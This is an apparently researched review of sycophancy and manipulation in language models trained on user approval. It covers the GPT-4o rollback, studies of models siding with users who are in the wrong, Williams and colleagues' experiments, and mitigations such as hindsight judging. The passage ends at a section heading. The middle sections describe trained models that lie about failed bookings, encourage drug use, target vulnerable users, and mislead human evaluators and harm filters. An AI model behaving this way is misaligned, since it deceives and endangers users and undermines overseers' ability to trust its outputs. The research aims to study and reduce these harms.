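The update combined several changes, including an extra reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because the trial had gone well.

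OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, it had concluded that something was wrong. The model was not only giving compliments but also validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI is less certain about the cause, but believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes user feedback probably amplified the shift, because that feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. This would match the invented case in which flattery wins once quality has less weight. The explanation is plausible, but neither account reports a comparison of the model with and without the thumbs-up signal, so the signal's own contribution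 is unknown. OpenAI also noticed that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied on much the same signal as the training. If people press thumbs-up for flattery, a model trained on thumbs-up will flatter, and a test that counts thumbs-up will score the flattery as an improvement. The experts' unease was one of the few signals that did not depend on users' immediate approval.

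OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the metrics look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, have volunteers try some models before release, and announce even small updates. In training, it planned to weight long-term satisfaction more heavily.

### Siding with people who are in the wrong

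Many people ask chatbots about quarrels, where mistakes are harder to check than factual errors because nobody can look up the answer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often eleven models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, 2026). On average, the models did so 49 per cent more often than people did.

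One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts whose writers the community had judged to be at fault, and the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of them. In an example that The Decoder reports, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The top human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply commended the writer's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate. On another set of questions, about harmful actions including forgery and lying, the models endorsed the action in 47 per cent of the answers that took a clear position.

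Three experiments then tested how such answers affected 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute where the community had blamed them, and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people talked to a chatbot for eight turns about a real conflict in their lives.

| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
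|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's tone | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, varying the supposed author | +43% | −21% |
| Real dispute, live conversation | +25% | −10% |

The figures compare people who received approval with people who received disapproval. Making amends included apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. In letters to the other person, 75 per cent of those who received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who received approval. Participants trusted a reply less when they were told it came from an AI rather than a person, but it affected their judgement just as much.

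Participants nevertheless rated the approving replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, and in the live conversation they were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use the model again. They may not have noticed the flattery. According to Stanford (2026), the models seldom told users outright that they were right, and used neutral, academic language instead. One man had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. A model told him that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a wish to understand the relationship.

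These experiments are good evidence that flattery affects people's judgement and that people prefer the model that flatters them. Training on this preference may make models flatter more, creating a feedback loop, but that is an inference because the experiments didn't train a model. The live chatbot was GPT-4o, instructed to treat the user's actions either as justified or as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to a preprint of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

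The study had no neutral chatbot, so the comparison can't show whether approval made people less willing to apologise, disapproval made them more willing, or both. The researchers say they left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval. They measured intentions after one conversation, not whether anyone later apologised.

### Does the flattery come from approval?

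If approval were the only cause, a model should become sycophantic only when preference training begins. Several studies in 2026 tested this on open models whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. A *base model* has learned only to predict text. *Supervised fine-tuning* then trains it to imitate example answers, and preference training, often by DPO, comes afterwards.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 such copies on multiple-choice questions. It measured how far the model's own answer led a rival answer, in log-odds, and how much that lead shrank when the prompt contained a claim such as "I think the answer is B". A claim that removes 2 units will overturn a lead of 1 but not a lead of 3. Claims already swayed every base model to some extent, and a professor's claim had more effect than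 an unreliable stranger's. Later training made the leads two to twenty times larger, so claims changed fewer answers, although they usually reduced the leads by at least as much as before. A test that only counts changed answers would show this as a fall in sycophancy.

The tendency to give in during a conversation developed differently. When the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept a correct answer, but every later version abandoned it more often than its base model did. This increase had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced it in the Tülu 3 family, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage. These were mostly small models giving one-letter answers, so results might differ in longer conversations.

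Studies of one family, OLMo 3, disagree about the role of preference training:

- *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO.
- *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) used several other measures, and found that supervised fine-tuning generally brought the largest increase and that DPO added little.
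- *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) found a sharp rise before either stage, when developers added instructions to the text the model was learning to predict. One measure of yielding went from 0.24 to 0.59.

Different measures probably explain much of the disagreement, but it also matters that "preference training" doesn't always involve anyone's approval. In part of OLMo 3's preference data, a GPT model judged the answers. In another part, one model wrote all the preferred answers and a different model wrote the rejected ones. Training on the second part alone made OLMo 3 more sycophantic than training on the full data did. In related tests, the more sycophantic the preferred model was relative to the rejected one, the more sycophantic the trained model became.

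These results are compatible with Shapira and colleagues' analysis, in which optimisation amplifies a tendency that the reference model already has. They rule out the simpler account in which human approval creates sycophancy from nothing. Approval may also act indirectly, because supervised fine-tuning often uses examples from existing assistants, which people's ratings may have shaped. The studies did not isolate a thumbs-up signal like GPT-4o's, so they can't show how much such a signal contributes.

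### Have newer models improved?

Cheng and colleagues tested models between March and August 2025. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found no quick improvement after the GPT-4o affair. Every model it measured gave more reasons for the user's position than against it, and sycophancy had shown a small upward trend since 2024 that was not statistically significant. In the paper's experiment, however, chatbots built to be more sycophantic than usual did not polarise people's choices, so sycophancy may affect some decisions much less than it affected people's willingness to apologise.

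Newer models are not necessarily less sycophantic. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared three generations of Google's Gemini models and found that average sycophancy rose from 1.43 in Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 in Gemini 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in Gemini 3.0, which was not significantly different from the Gemini 2.0 score. The rise was small overall and concentrated in certain kinds of question and certain model versions, so a single average can hide where the problem lies.

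### When agreement is right

Agreement is a fault only when it is undeserved. A model should give up a wrong answer when a user objects, and a professor's opinion on their own subject is a good reason to reconsider. People also sometimes need comfort. In a letter to *Science*, quoted in Simanaitis Says' *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University points out that people flatter one another too, and that strangers' verdicts on Reddit may be a poor guide to how people advise someone they know. Meng adds that making models less sycophantic could also make them seem less empathetic and less useful.

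In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues accept that no single human standard is right for a system that people use as an adviser, an editor and an assistant. They defend strangers' judgements as a reasonable standard for a system that many users regard as neutral, and note that paid online workers gave similar results. They can also answer part of the worry about empathy, because one of their experiments varied the reply's warmth separately from whether it approved. Warmth had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, so a model could kindly tell someone that they owe an apology.

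It is harder to know whether users would see an answer as flattery. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker et al., 2025) reviewed the field's methods and found that researchers were not testing how people perceive the answers.

The Reddit community had blamed the writer in all 2,000 disputes, so a model that condemned everybody would have got a perfect score. Including disputes where the writer was in the right would show whether a model can tell the difference, and would stop developers from replacing a model that always agrees with one that always finds fault.

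## Can a model learn to manipulate the people whose feedback rewards it?

When a reward comes from a person, a model can raise it by telling them what they already like to hear, but also by changing what they see, believe or want. Suppose someone asks an assistant to book a hotel and the booking system fails. An honest report of the failure will probably earn a thumbs-down. The assistant would get a better rating if it hid the error. It could also claim that the hotel is dirty, so that the person is glad not to have a room there. Over many conversations, it might even put them off travelling.

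The model doesn't have to intend any of this, because a thumbs-up counts the same in training whether the assistant served the person well or altered their view of what it had done. The three routes differ in how easily the person can find out. A traveller will discover the hidden error on arriving to find no room, and can check the false claim about dirt against other people's reviews. Someone whose wishes have changed may find nothing wrong, because they now have what they want.

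### Which version of the person counts?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, argue that "satisfy the user" has no single meaning once a system can alter what the user wants. In their example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. When she later asks it to order fast food, it cannot respect both her earlier and her current wishes. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might avoid the conflict by soothing her worries about her health, leaving her content with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

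The usual mathematics of reinforcement learning has one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues use a family of them, R(s, a, s′; θ), where θ stands for the person's current preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action a can change θ along with the state s:

P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

A designer who wants to add up the rewards must now decide which θ judges each step. The obvious choice is the person as they are at that moment:

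Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ)

Recommender systems that maximise clicks come close to manipulating their users in this way. For example, a system might be able to show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. He would score the first one at −100, but seeing it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who scores every later one at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, showing him the theories gives a total of 0 after two steps and +100 after three. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him, even though he doesn't currently want that.

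Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing whose judgement counts, and find a fault in each.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Changing the person can raise later rewards |
| The person at the end | Any change pays if the person approves of it afterwards |
| The person at the start | The system resists later changes of mind |
| The person as they would have become without the system | The system can't help them change for the better |
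| The person at each moment, with all influence forbidden | Doing nothing may be the only thing allowed |
| The person at this moment, ignoring the future | Tricks that work at once still pay |
| One version that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to decide which version that is |
| Every version, none of which may end up worse off than without the system | Doing nothing may again be all that is left |

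Holding the system to the person's original wishes seems the safest of these, since the system then gains nothing by making people easier to please, but it can still do harm. For example, a man named Derek might long to be a poet but hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original wish would push him into that life and keep him there, however miserable he became.

Ordinary RLHF most resembles the rule that judges a system by the person's views at the end. People rate an answer after reading it, so if the answer changes their views in a way that makes them rate it more highly, the system is rewarded for that change. Limiting how far ahead the system plans doesn't reliably prevent this kind of problem. A short horizon protects Bob, but it encourages clickbait because the system ignores the reader's later loss of trust.

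These toy examples use hand-picked numbers, so they prove that each rule can fail but don't show how often it would. Even with better data, the formula alone would not be enough to distinguish teaching from manipulation. The numbers in Bob's case could equally describe a student who dislikes the first lesson in a subject and comes to love the rest, and most people would want a teacher to persist with that student.

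### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether such behaviour would appear in a language model trained on its users' approval. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already had safety training, and repeated four steps:

1. The model talks with simulated users, for one or two turns, from openings that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote. There were about 128,000 openings in all.
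2. Another language model plays the user and rates each of the model's replies from 1 to 10.
3. The program treats the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest sixteenth as thumbs-down, and ignores the rest.
4. Training makes the replies in the first group more likely and those in the second less likely. It uses Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of from pairs.

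The researchers chose four kinds of conversation in which they expected trouble:

- *Therapy talk:* users describe an urge to do something harmful, such as gambling or drinking, and reward the model for supporting it. The model learned to encourage them.
- *Booking:* the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to cast doubt on the trip, or to carry on as if nothing had happened.
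- *Advice:* users are undecided about trying something harmful. In the simulation, those who try it have a good time and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead.
- *Politics:* users ask about a contested issue in a way that reveals their own opinion. The model learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion was.

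Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme, even though the model could discover it only through random variation in its replies. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a gambling habit, was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called this a temporary loan and told her it was proud of her.

The researchers acknowledge that two of the settings are contrived. Real booking tools don't fail every time, and harmful choices don't reliably lead to pleasant evenings. The experiments also cover only part of the argument, because no conversation lasted long enough to reshape anyone's preferences as Bob's system does. The booking model exploited what users couldn't see, and the advice model changed what users decided to do. Williams and colleagues call this *feedback gaming*, getting good feedback by means that don't serve the person who gives it,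 and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to people.

### How training can single out a few people

Most people who tell a therapist about a gambling problem don't want encouragement to gamble, but a few do. A model that can tell the two groups apart can learn to encourage only those few, so the majority's disapproval may not prevent the behavior.

Suppose honest answers earn a reward of 0.70 from every user, while answers that validate a harmful wish earn 0.90 from 2 per cent of users and 0.40 from the rest.

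| Policy | Calculation | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.70 | 0.700 |
| Validate everyone | 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.40 | 0.410 |
| Validate only the 2 per cent | 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.70 | 0.704 |

Targeting scores only 0.004 higher on average, too small a gain for a developer to notice. The gain is much easier to pick up in training because the validated users give the highest scores. In a method that learns from the top sixteenth of conversations, these 2 per cent of users would supply almost a third of the examples it trains on.

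Williams and colleagues ran this kind of test in the therapy setting. Each conversation began with notes about the user, as if from the chatbot's memory of earlier sessions. The notes implied that vulnerable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while still giving everyone else suitable advice.

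An obvious objection is that the notes all but labelled the victims. The researchers therefore tried weaker clues, with half the users vulnerable:

- In one test the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for the vulnerable and blue for the rest. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes called people gullible. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made the model more careful.
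- With no notes and only faint hints in the user's message, the model struggled to tell the groups apart in a single turn but managed it in two.
- When both groups opened with identical messages, the model could learn about a user only from what they said next. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 per cent of those with the others.

So the model doesn't need a label that mentions vulnerability. But finding half the population is much easier than finding a fiftieth of it. With the invented rewards, if q is the probability that a user is vulnerable, validation pays only when

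0.90q + 0.40(1 − q) > 0.70

which means that q must exceed 0.6. If half of all users are vulnerable, a clue that is slightly more than 1.5 times as common among them will do. If only 2 per cent are, Bayes' rule requires a clue more than 73 times as common. A long record of someone's past conversations might contain one. The experiments show that a model will use a strong clue to target a rare group, and a weak clue to target a common one, but they don't show it finding a rare group from faint hints.

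### Safeguards that made the problem harder to see

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of keeping the benefits of user feedback without the harm. One was to continue safety training throughout by mixing in examples from public collections of safe and unsafe answers. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when such examples made up 75 per cent of the training data.

The other approach was to have a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. The team tried a plain instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles, a five-point scale with a strict cut-off, and a version that used the rejected conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the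 model learned to talk users out of booking instead. This may be harder for users to notice, because a traveller soon discovers a false confirmation but may never suspect a remark about the weather in New York.

In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model became harmful by learning from borderline ones that passed. In the booking and advice settings, it missed much of the manipulation, even though the researchers had told it that booking users couldn't see the errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

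Standard tests gave little warning. The team ran two of Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests and a test for toxic language, and the trained models often scored about the same as the original. When 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the scores did not differ. Models given extra safety training sometimes scored better than the original but still encouraged harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, so a developer who relied on these scores would have wrongly concluded that the safety training had worked.

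A model trained only on advice conversations also lied about bookings, so the harmful habits spread beyond the kind of conversation used in training. The tests probably missed these habits because they included nothing resembling a vulnerable user. A developer can have another model check conversations like those used in training, which works when the harm is blatant. Outsiders usually can't do this because they don't have the training conversations.

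Newer tests measure manipulation directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) had people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India talk with a model about public policy, finance and health. It measured how often the model used manipulative techniques, and separately measured whether people's beliefs and behaviour changed. Separating the two is useful because a model can try to manipulate people and fail. But a test that samples ordinary participants could miss a model that misbehaves with only one person in fifty.

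### Reasoning that suits the reward

Williams and colleagues also had a trained therapy model write its reasoning in a private scratchpad before it answered. They gave it two versions of the same user, a man who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was afraid of losing his job. When the notes about him described him as open to examining his addiction, the model wrote a plan to help him stay clean. When the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot, it wrote that he needed the drug for his work and that validating his beliefs would keep him coming back, and then it told him to take some.

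The model almost always justified such advice by appealing to the user's own good, sometimes by misreading the facts it was given. It had not written out any reasoning during training, so training on the answers alone had changed how it argued for them. The researchers call this *motivated reasoning*, after the human habit of finding reasons for what one already wants to do. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) found the same in models that did reason during training.

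The scratchpad is not reliable evidence of the model's motives, because what a model writes before it answers need not be what produces the answer. The researchers also had to use an extreme prompt, which repeatedly demanded the model's deepest motives, to get more than vague remarks. The safer conclusion is that asking such a model to think before it answers won't make it notice that its advice is harmful, and that a reader learns little from finding kind intentions in its reasoning.

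### Misleading real evaluators

All these users were simulated, but Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had real people judge the answers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers trained models of about 7 billion parameters with ordinary RLHF, without deliberately rewarding deception.

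The reading task used two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so programs were rewarded for passing the two simplest tests available. This imitated the evaluators, who had checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

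Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more when they judged correctly. The table shows what changed after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Answers approved | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
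| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers themselves were hardly more correct than before. With the task-specific reward, the readers did worse than if they had tossed a coin.

Contradictions or irrelevant evidence often exposed the original model's wrong answers. After RLHF, the model made up plausible statistics and argued consistently for the wrong answer. Its programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, and faulty programs passed them. One such program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the official tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the original model's attempt.

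Wen and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they had not become careless. When the researchers rewarded a model for being right instead, it became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong, which suggests the problem was the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself. A method of detecting deception from a model's internal activity was nearly perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but little better than guessing on their own trained model.

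The evaluators might have caught more errors with more time, though many people who rate chatbots spend even less. The study also didn't test whether a model can target particular people, because its model knew nothing about the person who would judge it. Williams and colleagues argue that this makes evaluators harder to exploit than users, whose messages reveal a lot about them. If so, the results with paid evaluators may understate the risk of training on users' feedback.

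### From simulated users to real ones

Williams and colleagues trained their chatbot on simulated users. Using real people would have been expensive and, in the therapy setting, hard to justify. They defend the use of simulated users by citing the 2 per cent result, which suggests that a model could learn harmful encouragement even if only a few real people rewarded it. It is hard to believe that there are none. This is a good answer to the claim that such training is harmless, but it doesn't show how large the danger is. The simulated users rated every reply, whereas real users rate replies rarely and for many different reasons. Approval also dominated the reward in these experiments, while a commercial developer would normally combine it with other signals, as OpenAI did in the GPT-4o update.

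The size of the models is another reason for caution. Training on user feedback also made Google's Gemma 2 models harmful, including the 27-billion-parameter version, so the result isn't limited to one small model. But today's leading systems are far more capable. They may recognise and refuse harmful requests more reliably, or they may be better at working out which users will reward a harmful response, and these experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

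Evidence from deployed chatbots is suggestive at best. Williams and colleagues observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something dangerous came from some of the few companies publicly known to optimise for user feedback, including Chai Research. But companion apps also attract lonely people and long conversations, which could explain these cases, and nobody has compared the same chatbot with and without the feedback. The Chai system that Irvine and colleagues described also didn't retrain the chatbot.

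*Who's in Charge?* (2026) used thumbs ratings from Claude users to study whether people favour conversations that could weaken their control over their own beliefs and choices. These ratings are more direct evidence than any simulation, but each one covers a whole conversation and can't show how the same person would have rated a different reply. The study also found that, in the riskiest subjects, the rate of such conversations tended to be higher in months with more conversations overall. That could mean people like them, or only that the mix of users and questions had changed.

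There is much less doubt that current models could influence people if training pushed them to. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared several leading models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The models were following instructions to persuade and had not learned to do so from participants' approval, so this is evidence of ability, not of feedback gaming. On a 100-point scale of agreement with a political position, the models moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, including four world champions. In a test with real money, chatting with the AI raised the amount people donated to charity from a £1 bonus by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for chatting with a professional fundraiser.

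The advantage seems to have come from the amount of information. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods, since how strongly they felt that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' average effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Their effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. This fading limits the lasting damage from a single conversation, but it doesn't weaken the incentive to manipulate, because users press thumbs-up while the effect is still at its strongest.

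## What reduces these harms, and how well does it work?

One remedy for flattery and manipulation is to ask people to judge advice after they know how it turned out. Others change how the reward treats agreement, which effects of an answer can earn reward, how much training can change the model, or what developers test before release. These remedies go further than mixing in safety data or filtering out harmful conversations, which left much of the harm in place in Williams and colleagues' experiments.

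### Judging after the consequences

Someone who rates advice straight away has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself shapes the guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, let the judge see the outcome first. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and could hurt people, so their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, works in four steps:

1. The chatbot advises a customer.
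2. The customer, who may be simulated, decides what to do.
3. A language model acting as a *world model* simulates the outcome, such as whether the purchase has the feature the customer needed.
4. The judge rates the conversation in the light of that outcome, and training uses the rating as in ordinary RLHF.

The designer can keep the chatbot's claims out of the world model's prompt. A false claim can then change what the customer buys but not what the customer finds out afterwards. The world model will still make mistakes, but the chatbot can't gain by making them worse.

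In one test case, a customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The chatbot could see that set A had 8K and cost $1,860, set C had 8K and cost $1,438, and set B cost $1,010 but had no resolution specified. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that B had 8K, and the customer bought it. The one trained with hindsight recommended C.

Suppose B turns out not to have 8K. The ratings below are invented, but the last column follows the study's measure of utility. A purchase that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. Any other purchase scores the price of the cheapest item that meets the requirement, divided by the price paid.

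| Advice | Rating at once | Rating after delivery | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| B has 8K and costs $1,010 | 5 | 1 | −1 |
| C is the cheapest set with 8K, at $1,438 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Training on the first rating reinforces the lie, and training on the second reinforces the truth.

The researchers generated 10,000 training comparisons, with Llama 3.1 70B as both the customer and the world model. After training on immediate ratings, Llama 2 7B received almost perfect ratings (0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1), but its customers' average utility was −0.71, so on average they would have been better off buying nothing. Training with hindsight instead lowered the rating to 0.41 but raised utility to 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 when the much smaller Llama 2 simulated the outcomes itself.

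Two hundred people then shopped with a version of Llama 3 8B trained in one of the two ways.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at once (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

This is good evidence that hindsight can produce more honest advice about products. However, the researchers assigned the features that participants shopped for, and checking whether a television has 8K is much easier than simulating how advice about a quarrel affects a marriage.

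How well hindsight works also depends on what the judge sees. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot mentioned only the more expensive one. The customer learned that the purchase met the requirement but never found out about the cheaper one, so the chatbot was not penalized for the omission. A version of hindsight that reveals the facts about every option would expose the omission.

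A judge working in hindsight has to see a long stretch of outcomes to catch slow harms. If each day is worth between 0 and 1 to a person and the discount factor is 0.99, their whole future is worth at most 100. By the paper's formula, a judge who sees the first 30 days can still miss a difference of up to 73 points between two policies, while a judge who sees a year can miss at most about 2.5.

Feedback given in hindsight helps least when the advice has changed what the person wants. In Williams and colleagues' advice setting, simulated users who tried something harmful enjoyed it, so they would presumably have approved of the advice in hindsight too.

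### Penalising agreement

A developer can instead leave the judgements as they are and correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. In the earlier case of the business plan, the flattering answer scored 1.14 and the honest one 1.10, so subtracting 0.04 from the flattering answer is enough. When there are many possible answers, the penalty is

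λ = max(0, β × ln(m₁ / m₀))

where m₁ and m₀ are again the averages of exp(r/β) over agreeing and correcting answers. Subtracting λ from the score of every agreeing answer brings m₁ down to m₀, and training then leaves the rate of agreement where it was. Among all the policies that are no more sycophantic than the reference model, this one is closest to the policy that ordinary RLHF would have produced.

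The penalty doesn't remove sycophancy that a model had before training, so a model that flattered 20 per cent of the time will still do so afterwards. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty, but they cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar one reduced sycophancy when a program chose the best of several answers.

The penalty also requires a program that can detect agreement and identify when the user is wrong. In an example from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), agreeing with someone who believes that 18 − 12 is 6 is genuine agreement, whereas agreeing that it is 5 may be sycophantic. A penalty on all agreement would penalize both. Agreement is also difficult to detect, because a model can endorse a view by choosing which facts to mention. Shapira and colleagues warn that a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the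 detector's errors.

One precaution is to balance the training data. For each trivia question, *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) creates one prompt in which the user believes a wrong answer and one in which the user believes the right answer. Training favours correcting the user in the first and agreeing in the second, so a model that always disagrees would get half the prompts wrong.

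### Does the model still listen to good reasons?

A model that resists pressure should still change its answer when it receives evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured yielding to pressure and updating on evidence separately in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. They tested yielding on questions that a model had answered correctly, by having the user suggest a wrong answer without giving a reason. They tested updating on questions it had answered wrongly, by supplying a note with supporting evidence. Before any extra training, Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 70.5 per cent of its correct answers under pressure and corrected 60.7 per cent of its wrong ones when given evidence.

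The researchers then used DPO to train the model either only to resist pressure or both to resist pressure and to update. The table shows the changes in percentage points. Less yielding and more updating are better.

| Questions | Resist only: yielding | Resist only: updating | Both: yielding | Both: updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
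| Little-known facts (PopQA) | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Fact checking (EX-FEVER) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Mathematics (AQuA) | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

In fact checking, training the model only to resist pressure also removed most of its ability to learn from evidence. A developer who measured only yielding would have considered this training a success. Training on both goals restored this ability in fact checking but made the model yield more in mathematics. Results for other models were also mixed. Qwen3 8B rarely yielded before training, and training it to resist pressure made it yield more on all four sets of questions.

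Yielding and updating may be hard to separate because, as Ma and colleagues found, the parts of the network that drive them overlap considerably. All four models also made less use of a note when the user presented its contents as a personal opinion. This is a fault when the user has supplied the evidence, though it is sensible when the user is guessing.

### Several rewards in place of one

Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, try to reward resistance and responsiveness at the same time. For each question they prepare two sets of evidence that support opposite conclusions, and record how the model answers each when nobody is pressing it. A user who claims authority then insists on one of the conclusions. The reward has five parts:

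- *Pressure resistance:* the new answer doesn't contradict the one the model gave to the same evidence without pressure.
- *Context fidelity:* the new answer agrees with that earlier one.
- *Position consistency:* when the evidence goes against the user, the model takes the side that the evidence supports.
- *Agreement penalty:* the model loses reward for hedging or for endorsing the user's opinion.
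- *Correctness:* in mathematics and physics, the answer matches a verifiable one.

The comparison answer changes with the evidence, so a model can't score well by stubbornly repeating one view.

Training reduced sycophancy by about 16 or 17 percentage points in all five models tested on one of Sharma and colleagues' tests, in which the user suggests a wrong answer. Sycophancy remained common, with Llama 3.1 8B's rate falling from 71.5 to 55.0 per cent. Training didn't help with questions built on a mistaken premise, or with moral sycophancy. Mohsin and colleagues explain that in these cases a model has to challenge the premise, which is different from resisting a claim of authority.

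The paper also reports that removing any one part of the reward mainly harms the behaviour that part was meant to produce. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the measures closely mirror the rewards and rely on the same scoring program. The figures for the trained Llama 3.1 on factual and opinion questions are identical to four decimal places, so one set is probably a mistake. The training program also still adds the five parts into a single total. If the weights are badly chosen, a gain in one part can outweigh a loss in another, as approval outweighed quality in the business plan.

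In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) reward each step of a model's reasoning for the uncertainty it removes. If a step takes the model from two equally likely answers to 90 per cent confidence in one of them, uncertainty falls from 0.69 to 0.33 nats and the reward is about 0.37. A step that made the model equally confident of the wrong answer would get the same reward, so the method also needs a final reward for a correct answer, which limits it to questions with known answers.

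A *Bayesian truth serum* doesn't need an answer key in principle. Each member of a group gives an answer and predicts what the others will answer, and the method rewards answers that are more common than predicted. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), a reward of this kind cut sycophancy on one dataset from 23 to 4 per cent and raised accuracy from 80 to 93 per cent. But rewarding only the predictions reduced sycophancy nearly as much, and the researchers could not establish why. Without an explanation, it is hard to know whether the method would work on open-ended advice.

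### Ignoring gains that come from changing a person

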